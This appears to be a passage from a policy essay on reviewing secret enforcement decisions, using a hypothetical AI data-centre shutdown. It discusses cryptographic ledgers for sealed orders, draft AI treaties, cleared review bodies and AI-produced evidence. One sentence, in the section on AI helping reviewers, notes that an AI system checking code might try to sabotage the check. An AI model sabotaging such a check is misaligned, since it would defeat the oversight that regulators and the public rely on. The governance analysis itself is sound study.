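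A hidden rule limits what the public can learn from a valid proof. Suppose the enforcement authority's secret rule requires two independent sources before a shutdown, and the authority proves that the file on the data centre complies. If the rule instead allowed a shutdown whenever the director wanted one, the proof would look the same. Outsiders would learn that the authority fixed its rule beforehand and did not change it to suit the case, which is useful protection against arbitrary decisions but not against a bad rule.

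The NSA could have proved that its bulk collection of phone records complied with the court's secret interpretation of the law, and the public would still not have known that the interpretation covered nearly everyone. The agency also compared new records with thousands of numbers that did not meet the court's standard of suspicion. But if every comparison had required a proof that the number was on an approved list, the agency could not have produced proofs for those numbers, and the judges might have discovered the problem in 2006 instead of 2009.

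A computer also has to be able to test the rule. A program can check whether a file lists two sources or whether an order has expired, but it can check whether records are "relevant" to an investigation, or whether closing a whole building is proportionate, only if somebody first replaces those words with a cruder test. Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2018), in *On the Incommensurability of Laws and Technical Mechanisms*, point out that engineers judge a system by whether it correctly solves a fully specified problem, while people judge a law partly by whether it is legitimate and expresses their society's values.

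In *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, the cryptographers Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) argue that any surveillance process involving private information about people who are not under suspicion must follow public, unclassified procedures. Only the details of a particular investigation may stay secret. This principle is a better starting point for training limits than secret rules are.

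Proofs about a hidden rule would be more helpful where there is a good reason to hide it, as with the NSA's classified benchmark for AI models. The agency could commit once to a passing score and then prove, for each model, that it had applied that score. A developer would still not know the score, but could check that a better-connected rival had not faced an easier one. The proof would not show that the agency had run the test fairly.

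### A public ledger for sealed orders

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) built and timed parts of a system for ordinary criminal investigations. American police can get a court order requiring a technology company to hand over someone's emails or other data. The judge often seals the order, hiding it from the public, and forbids the company to tell the customer. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, affecting 57,392 accounts.

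The seals are supposed to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests, found that courts often forget them. As in the surveillance court, hardly anyone appeals an approval. Smith proposed that each sealed order have a public cover sheet giving basic facts such as the type of data, the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues turned this idea into a system built around a public ledger, a list that people can add to but not edit:

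1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, together with at least the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a proof that the request is consistent with the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the agency's posted commitment. It then hands over the data and posts a commitment to what it supplied, with a proof that it stayed within the order.
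4. Anyone can check the proofs. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to release the order and can confirm that it is the original.

These checks would stop some known abuses. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A company that required a valid digital signature would have turned the prosecutor away.

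The designers assumed that agencies and companies might cheat, but that judges would follow the procedure and at worst forget to unseal an order. They also worried that criminals in a quiet district might notice that a local judge had just approved surveillance and change their behaviour. The judge could therefore sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of judges.

The most useful proof shows that an identifier in the agency's request, such as an email address, is the same as the one in the judge's order. Another version shows only that the identifier matches the one in one of up to 1,000 recent orders, which hides which judge approved it. Each proof is 287 bytes, about the length of two or three sentences. Making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, far less than the hours or days an order normally takes. Checking a simple proof took a few milliseconds, and checking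 one that covered 1,000 orders took about a third of a second.

This type of proof is vulnerable during setup, which requires random numbers that someone must then destroy. Anyone who kept them could produce convincing proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and bodies from other branches of government, each contribute some of the randomness. The proofs are then sound if even one participant behaves honestly. For a global authority, rival governments could contribute the randomness, since they would be unlikely to conspire.

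### Statistics across hundreds of judges

The same system produces figures on how much surveillance the courts approve. Each judge splits a figure into twelve shares and sends one to each of the design's twelve regional appeals courts, whose servers do the calculation. The individual figures stay secret as long as at least one server is uncompromised. The design uses these servers because having every judge take part directly in a multi-party computation proved too slow, and one judge going offline could stop it.

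With this arrangement, Frankle and colleagues added up figures from 1,000 judges, roughly the size of the federal judiciary, in less than 20 seconds. The direct method took nearly eight minutes for 300. Questions such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders for Google data took much longer to answer, up to tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. The team simulated all the courts on one powerful computer with invented figures, so a real network would probably be slower, though the delay hardly matters for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

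The result is accurate only if the judges' entries are. If a judge leaves out five orders, the total will be wrong even though the servers run the calculation correctly.

### Finding out who exceeded an order

The ledger works best when the agency and the company check each other. If an agency asks for more than it posted, the company can tell the judge. If the two collude, they can post nothing or post false but consistent entries. Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology can prevent this, and they rely on the judge at a later trial to demand the ledger entries before admitting the evidence. They also suggest using the ledger for national security surveillance, but this safeguard would be much weaker there because much of what intelligence agencies collect never reaches a trial.

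*SAMPL*, a 2019 paper by Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, objects that companies might be afraid to report an agency. It cites a Justice Department finding that phone company employees had given the FBI records after only a verbal or emailed request. Its framework puts an independent "Enforcer" between the agency and the company, who checks every request and reply against the limits in the judge's order before sending it on. The Enforcer sees dates and a code name but not the customer's real identity or the content of the emails. The Enforcer can also tell whether the agency asked for too much or the company supplied too much.

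Panwar and colleagues also complain that the 2018 proofs show only that an agency knows what an order says, not that the agency obeys it. The complaint is somewhat unfair, because a proof that two email addresses match does show compliance on that point. But the proofs the 2018 team built would not reveal that a company had handed over three years of messages when the judge allowed three months.

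The Enforcer closes that gap by bringing back a trusted overseer. Panwar and colleagues suggest the Justice Department's inspector general, whose office already audits the FBI after the fact. An Enforcer learns less than an ordinary cleared reviewer, so it has less to leak. But somebody still has to appoint and pay one, and a captured Enforcer could let excessive requests through.

### No known use in court

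No court is known to have adopted any of these systems. *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* (MIT News, August 2018) reported that Frankle's team was exploring whether to build a prototype with individual federal judges. Judge Smith hoped court administrators would embrace the idea once it was working. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, March 2025) still treated cryptographic accountability as a new idea that Congress might one day write into law.

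The measured times suggest that speed is not the obstacle for the courts. More likely, they hold back because they would bear the cost and any blame for a leak, while the public would get most of the benefit.

### What the authority could prove about the data centre

The enforcement authority could prove four things about its order while keeping the order secret:

| Claim | What the authority would publish |
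|---|---|
| The order existed by the day of the shutdown | A commitment to the order, entered on a public ledger by that day |
| An authorised reviewer signed it | A proof that the hidden order carries the digital signature of someone on the list of reviewers |
| Nobody has altered it since | The original text and random number, shown later to a court or the public |
| The yearly total is correct | A sum with a proof that it counts every order on the ledger |

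A signature shows that someone used the reviewer's key, but it doesn't show that the reviewer read the file. A dated commitment doesn't stop the authority from committing to ten versions of its reasons and later revealing whichever one looks best. To prevent this, the authority would have to number its orders and post exactly one commitment for each.

Commitments could be more useful for the evidence than for the order. If the authority committed to the engineer's report before inspectors entered the building, it could not later add details the inspectors found and attribute them to the engineer. A cleared judge could check this by comparing the report with the code.

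The company could protect itself in the same way. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains how an AI developer can commit to facts about a model, such as its training data, and reveal them later to a regulator. If the company had posted a commitment to its training logs every night, it could show after the shutdown that it had not rewritten the March logs in response to the accusation. The logs could still have been false from the start, so inspectors would want to compare them with the electricity records.

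Arms control experts have long considered similar methods. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe. Later proposals would let states fix their treaty declarations at the start and reveal them in stages.

No such method can show that the engineer told the truth. If a competitor paid for a false report, the authority could still commit to the report, have a reviewer sign it and prove that it satisfied every rule on evidence. A proof also cannot show that the training limit is sensible. The ledger contains only what people post there, so the authority could not use it to prove that it had issued no other orders.

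### The danger of false assurance

A critic could argue that these proofs would make the authority look more trustworthy than it is. Few people would read the caveats on a mathematically verified shutdown, and many would take it to mean that the company was guilty. Officials might also welcome a system that can be used to settle the easy questions impressively and distract from the hard ones.

There is some evidence for this worry. In *Security Is Not Enough*, Monteiro (2026) describes how the software designer Ray Ozzie proposed a way for police to unlock encrypted phones with the manufacturer's help. A cryptographer who saw the presentation immediately found that a criminal could trick the police into unlocking someone else's phone. The US attorney general still cited the proposal in a 2019 speech in favour of police access. Monteiro argues more broadly that a secure procedure does not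 settle whether the government should have the power.

Public checks also need someone to carry them out. Bellon and colleagues studied the government's published figures on national security letters, which let the FBI demand customer records without going to a judge. They found mistakes, which officials corrected only after the researchers reported them. The figures were ordinary yearly totals, far easier to understand than a cryptographic proof.

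Defenders can reply that proof of a narrow claim is still better than a reviewer's unsupported word, as long as the authority states exactly what the proof covers. If computers check dates, signatures and totals, cleared reviewers can spend their time deciding whether to believe the engineer.

A stronger reply is to make the authority's power depend on the ledger. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes "transparent decryption", in which several trustees each hold part of a key and use it only after seeing proof that the required public record exists. In ARLEAS, a similar design from 2021, police can read an encrypted message only with a judge's authorisation and proof that information about the interception is on a public ledger. Monteiro notes that this design can still fail if the judge and the police act together in bad faith.

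This approach may suit shutdown orders better than surveillance. A treaty could let national officials cut a data centre's power only if the order is recorded on the ledger. Unlike the target of a wiretap, the company would know about the order and have a strong reason to check for the entry, so officials would probably be unable to carry out an unlogged order.

The ledger would not record pressure applied without an order. The NSA needed no judge's signature and no one's key when it asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. An enforcement authority could likewise phone the managers and suggest that they switch off the machines voluntarily, and its published total for the year would still be correct.

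## Could a small cleared body check a global AI enforcement authority?

Researchers have begun to draft treaties that would create an authority like the one in the data-centre case. They have worked out in far more detail how to find and count AI chips than how to check a decision that rests on secret evidence.

### What the proposals say

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, need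 written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Two bodies would run the treaty. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor data centres and gather information. The Council would appoint the technical body's director and could recall them. It could also veto the body's decisions.

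The technical body would have no full intelligence service of its own. Scher and colleagues thought that creating one would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to spy on each other's AI projects. States would pass on what they learned, and whistleblowers could report in confidence. But the draft requires the technical body to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Suppose the engineer works in China and talks to American intelligence. If the Americans sent the report to the technical body, China would get a copy, so they would probably withhold it or send something too vague to act on. Another clause protects whistleblowers' identities, but the draft does not settle which clause takes priority.

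A state with "credible information" about dangerous AI work can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If both Council members agree, the host country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block any inspection of its own data centres. Nuclear inspections have a similar weakness, since permanent members of the Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from penalties. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that any AI regime include a way to prevent this.

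If the Council finds a violation, it can require a country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The harshest measures don't need a Council decision: a single state with "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty may, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the machines. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, but it need not publish any evidence. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so a Council member that had attacked the wrong site could apparently veto a finding against itself.

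The draft provides for no court or independent reviewer. Only states can raise a dispute, so the company would have to persuade its own government to complain, as people on the UN terrorism list once had to. Unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. That would at least make the company's case easier to judge, because a reviewer would have to measure the training run but not guess at motives.

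Most other plans are no more specific about review. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals. Six include challenge inspections, five include whistleblower protections, and four rely on human intelligence or interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) comes closer to an outside check. It suggests international search warrants approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has consented to.

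*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a small independent body, with members from fields such as AI safety, public health and law, that would say whether organisations' answers about who controls their AI are sound. Its only power would be to make it visible when somebody went ahead without an answer, and it would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years. The mixed membership is worth copying, but this body would assess statements that organisations choose to give it, which is much easier than assessing an informant's report that a government wants to hide.

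None of this is close to becoming law. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), an international appeal for red lines on AI called for a world body to audit and certify compliance, but none of the twenty jurisdictions has adopted the idea.

### The argument for global policing

The vulnerable world hypothesis is a more sweeping argument for such an authority. It starts from the possibility that someone will invent a technology so destructive and so easy to use that civilisation could not survive its spread. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and had the means, punishing them afterwards would be no use. Governments would have to stop such people before they acted, and some world institution would have to compel any government that refused to try.

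In one illustration, everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. To guard against abuse, the officers are themselves closely monitored by software and other people, but this leaves open who appoints those people and what happens when they object.

The argument includes a warning that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. It leaves open whether the benefits are worth that risk. If the hypothesis is correct, though, review becomes both more important and harder. After the loss of a few cities, the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and a reviewer who defended the innocent would have few allies.

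### Five premises

The case for a small cleared body rests on five premises:

1. States can give the body the evidence without the secrets getting out.
2. Its members can judge the evidence for themselves.
3. They will object when an order is unjustified.
4. Their objection will stop the order or expose it.
5. Outsiders can tell that all of this is so.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. But they depend on each other, and a change that makes one more likely can make another less likely. For example, a Chinese member would be more likely to object to an order based on American intelligence, but the Americans would show that member less of it.

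Overseers have a fairly good record of keeping secrets, although someone did leak the House's Pike report. Aldrich Ames, who spied for the Soviet Union, was a CIA officer, not an overseer. But governments often protect their most sensitive secrets by withholding them from overseers, as Norway's committee and the UN Ombudsperson have found. In the data-centre case, the engineer's name could be the most important fact, because a reviewer who doesn't know it can hardly find out whether a competitor was paying him.

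Reviewers can judge the evidence independently only if they have something to compare it with. The IAEA could expose the forged Niger letters because it had copies to check, whereas the American surveillance court had only the NSA's false description of the phone-records programme. A reviewer of the shutdown would need to see the company's power records and question the managers.

The reviewer also needs the right skills. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being able to build a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no countable equivalent, and that checking them requires an inspector as capable as what it inspects. Measuring the size of a training run is more like counting centrifuges, which favours limits on the number of arithmetic operations, even though that number is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

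Reviewers have objected more often than a sceptic might expect. PCLOB's majority condemned the phone-records programme, the surveillance court ruled against the agencies' search filters, and most of the UN Ombudsperson's completed reviews ended in removal from the list. The premise that reviewers will object is the best supported of the five, but it holds only while independent people keep their posts. President Trump's removals left PCLOB with one member. If the Executive Council could recall reviewers as it can recall the technical body's director, they would be as vulnerable to removal as PCLOB's members were.

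An objection has the most effect when the rules attach a consequence to it. The Ombudsperson's recommendations to remove a name, for example, take effect by default. Without such a rule, the effect depends on whether those in power are willing to act on the objection. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records more than a year after PCLOB reported, and the IAEA's correction did not stop the invasion of Iraq.

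The hardest part is satisfying outsiders that the review is honest. PCLOB could explain its objections in public only because of Snowden's leaks, and the Data Protection Review Court gives every complainant the same reply, so outsiders have nothing to judge it by. A new world body would also have no past cases to point to. People would have to decide whether to trust its first approval before any inquiry could show whether its approvals meant much.

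### What changes at global scale

Each country grants its own security clearances. An American clearance shows that the American government trusts someone, which may count against them with the Chinese government. A reviewer acceptable to both governments might have to let two rival intelligence services look into their finances, family and past. Either service could later use what it found to pressure them.

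Intelligence services also commonly share material on the condition that the recipient not pass it on without permission. Scher and colleagues mention that this "third party rule" can exclude even oversight bodies. So the authority might have the engineer's report but no right to show it to its own reviewers. The founding treaty could bar the authority from relying on intelligence that its reviewers can't see, but then states would share less with the authority.

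When the American surveillance court gets something wrong, Congress can change the law, another court can disagree, and voters can replace the legislators who did nothing. No court or electorate has such power over a world authority. National judges could still block an order locally, as European judges did in Yassin Kadi's case, but that would protect only companies in countries with independent courts. It would also give companies planning a prohibited run a reason to choose a country whose courts often overrule the authority.

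A reviewer would also have to work quickly. The UN Ombudsperson's reviews can take more than a year, which is far too slow for a case about a half-trained model that the company could move abroad in a day. Under the draft treaty, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough to persuade other states to wait before using force. In a single evening, a reviewer could ask whether the authority has the engineer's original report or only a summary, whether the intercept came from an independent source, whether the engineer has been wrong before, and whether a freeze would do instead of a shutdown. A fuller review would have to come afterwards.

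Governments may be just as rushed when they design the body. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that American and Chinese officials start preparing verification measures in their existing talks on AI. A forum post from September, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, predicts that the president will make the crucial decisions in a rush, with no multiyear process to set up a technical bureaucracy first. If so, governments would probably add oversight only after the inspectors and their powers were in place.

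The authority might also depend more on informants over time. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms let people train dangerous models with fewer chips, the authority would have fewer satellite pictures to show and would rely more on insiders. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so even a vague summary of an insider's report might identify the insider.

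### When the evidence comes from an AI system

Now suppose the accusation against the company rests on analysis by the authority's own classified AI system instead of an engineer's word. The system has processed millions of power readings and intercepted messages, and has flagged the data centre as almost certainly hosting a prohibited run. A reviewer would then have no human accuser whose motives they could question.

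Writing in Just Security, Deeks calls this kind of situation a "double black box". Classification hides the decision from the public, and the workings of the AI system hide the reasons for it even from the officials who make it. A cleared reviewer can see the decision but may still find no explanation to assess.

In *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt published by the Miller Center, Deeks writes that the lawyers who are supposed to keep agencies within the law cannot easily tell which factors an algorithm weighs, or whether someone obtained its training data unlawfully. Power shifts to the engineers who decide what the system should prioritize. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace, because secrecy already conceals who made a mistake and nobody has settled whether to blame the developer, the contractor or the official who relied on the output. Officials have misdescribed the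 NSA's tools to the surveillance court even when no AI was involved. Deeks also expects leaks to become a weaker check as agencies use AI. One likely reason is that a program doing the work of forty analysts leaves forty fewer people who might notice something wrong and tell a journalist.

A reviewer can test a system without understanding how it works by checking its past results, as an intelligence officer does with an informant's reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system monitors 10,000 data centres, ten of which are breaking the rules. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, or about 100 sites. Only nine of the roughly 109 flagged data centres are then guilty, so a flagged site has about an 8% chance of being guilty, even though officials could truthfully call the system 99% accurate. That chance is high enough to justify sending inspectors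 but far too low to justify closing a business permanently.

The reviewer needs the system's error rates to do this sum. Deeks thinks the surveillance court would ask for such figures if an application to wiretap someone relied on AI. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, is less sure and suggests that Congress require them. The authority would struggle to produce reliable figures, because it would have few proven violations to test the system on, and a state that learned how the system worked could design a data centre to fool it.

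Patel also notes that existing rules on reporting to Congress were designed for separate, identifiable actions, such as a covert operation, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. The authority would have to log every alert, including the ones its staff ignored. Otherwise, reviewers would never find out that it had acted on an alert about one company and ignored an identical alert about a company with better connections. Deeks proposes an expert board, possibly modeled on PCLOB. Patel considers cleared, independent oversight of this kind critical, but thinks PCLOB would need a much wider mission and far more resources to provide it.

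AI might help the reviewers too. Scher suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only whether it contains prohibited research, so that no human inspector sees trade secrets. A similar system could compare the engineer's report with the company's logs. But outsiders would have to trust that the right program ran on the right files, and that nobody had tricked the program. Scher also notes that the AI might try to sabotage the check.

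### Five designs for the data-centre order

Designers of a review body have several options, and they could combine most of them:

| Design | Gain | Cost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members named by rival states | No single government can win over all of them | States show the body less | Deadlock, or sabotage by a hostile member |
| A standing opposing advocate | Somebody's job is to attack the file | One more person knows the secret | The advocate misses what only the managers could explain |
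| Power to suspend an order | A bad order stops at once | So may a good one | Members are too frightened to use it |
| Automatic expiry and later publication | The authority has to justify an order again, and eventually in public | A guilty company may restart its machines | Routine renewals and late, heavily redacted reports |
| Inspection before any penalty | The case comes to rest on evidence both sides can examine | Some true reports lead to no penalty | A powerful state keeps the inspectors out |

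If the body's members come from rival states, much depends on the voting rule. Suppose the United States and China each name two members, and the four choose a fifth. If any one member could suspend an order, either country's members could suspend any order against that country's companies. If suspension needed all five votes, the country whose intelligence had started the case could always block it. A simple majority would usually leave the decision to the fifth member, whom both governments would then have reason to court, threaten and spy on. If the four could not agree on a fifth member, the seat would stay empty and votes would often tie.

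A hostile member can do damage without winning any votes. The member may give a prohibited run time to finish by asking for another week of study, and could get the engineer killed by tipping off their own government. A strict deadline deals with the delay. The body could limit the risk to the engineer by revealing his identity only to the fifth member, but the company's country would then have to trust that one person's judgment of whether the engineer was honest.

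An advocate who works on every case has an advantage over one appointed for a single case, because a standing advocate might remember, for example, that the same informant had sent inspectors to an empty warehouse a year earlier. The hard part is still questioning the managers without revealing the accusation. The advocate might send the same long questionnaire to twenty companies, with the few questions that matter scattered through it. The advocate would also need an office and a safe that the authority's staff could not get into, given what happened in London in January 2026.

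Reviewers might rarely use their power to suspend a shutdown, even though it looks like the strongest safeguard, because anyone who voted to restart the machines would be blamed if the model turned out to be dangerous. They could more easily vote to reduce the shutdown to a freeze, which would keep the machines off and preserve the files while inspectors were on their way. A mistaken freeze would do less harm than restarting a dangerous model or shutting down a safe one.

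If a freeze on a data centre lapses after ten days unless the reviewers extend it, a country protecting a violator needs only a tied vote to reopen the data centre. A tie would keep it closed if the freeze lasted until the reviewers suspended it. The draft treaty already uses expiry for emergency changes to the training limits. The technical body's director can make these changes at once, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The draft sets no such time limit on sabotage or military strikes, which can continue until the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, until the hardware is surrendered or destroyed, or until the attacking state decides that the threat is over.

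Later publication would give outsiders a record to judge. Patel takes the declassified surveillance rulings as a sign that governments can reveal more about secret programmes than they usually assume. Given the delay over the ruling of March 17, 2026, letting the reviewers control the release would be safer, with a cryptographic commitment to show that nobody had rewritten the text.

The rule that intelligence may trigger an inspection but not a penalty does the most to reduce reliance on the secret file. It also fits well with rewards for informants, because an engineer who is paid only after inspectors confirm a report has much less reason to invent one. Scher points to the American financial regulator's programme, which since 2010 has paid whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collected, more than $2 billion in total.

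The draft treaty applies this rule to inspections but not to attacks, since a state may bomb a data centre on "credible evidence" that no inspector has checked. The rule also does little against a state that refuses to let inspectors in. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse, and that no member has ever done so. Nobody therefore knows how a powerful state would respond to such a demand.

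AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies before anyone makes an accusation. Under "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would get broad physical access to the leading companies and could read, but not alter, internal messages and work logs. The engineer's secret report would matter much less, because an inspector could look for the training run directly. Inspectors would not find a hidden site, however, because they could only inspect companies they know about. The inspections would also give each country a close view of its rival's most valuable industry. American agents used the UN's inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping, so each government would find it hard to believe that the other's inspectors were not spying.

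### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could argue that even honest reviewers would approve nearly everything. Suppose mistakenly shutting down a data centre costs $100 million, and a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of damage. Closing the data centre then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of guilt is above about 0.01%. A conscientious reviewer who accepted those figures would approve an order even if it was almost certainly wrong. The draft treaty's opening lines warn of the deaths of all people, which would push the required probability lower still. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the body's approval, even if nobody had captured it.

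The sceptic can add that the successful precedents had advantages that a world authority would lack. PCLOB had Snowden's leaks, a Congress that could change the law and a federal court that reached the same view. The Ombudsperson decides about people whom the great powers can usually let go without losing much. Taking one businessman off a list is a small concession compared with letting a rival reopen its largest data centre. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos 2026) reports that Deeks herself, in a lecture in March, doubted that international agreements would do much to limit secret uses of AI, because such limits are hard to enforce, and expected more from domestic oversight.

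On this view, a weak review body could be worse than none, because officials could announce that independent experts had examined the evidence and found it sound. If there were no such body, everybody would know that the shutdown rested on the authority's word. A sceptic would therefore refuse to let the authority punish anyone on secret evidence, and accept that some violators would escape.

### The defender's case

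The defender can reply that the expected-loss calculation compares only closing the data centre with doing nothing. A ten-day freeze with a prompt inspection prevents most of the same harm at a small fraction of the cost. Reviewers could approve freezes on the engineer's report alone and require much better evidence for anything longer. They would still make mistakes about freezes, but those mistakes would be brief and the company could be compensated.

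The defender would also argue that the sceptic should compare the body with what states do now. Powerful states already act on secret intelligence without asking anyone, as Israel did when it bombed the suspected reactor in Syria. If governments come to fear a rival's AI as much as they fear its nuclear weapons, they will probably consider bombing data centres too. A body that could delay such an attack for three days and send someone to inspect the site would be valuable even if it sometimes failed.

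Rivalry between the United States and China may even help, because each would have its own intelligence on the same building and a strong motive to expose the other's false claims. PCLOB and the surveillance court could not count on either of these. Both countries would also have companies at risk, so an American official who wanted a Chinese data centre closed on the word of one informant would have to consider that China might use the same procedure against a data centre in Texas.

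That last argument works only if the procedure applies to both governments. A good test would be whether each agreed in advance to admit inspectors to its own data centres based on a tip from the other, with no right to refuse. Under the draft treaty's consensus rule, neither would have to admit them.
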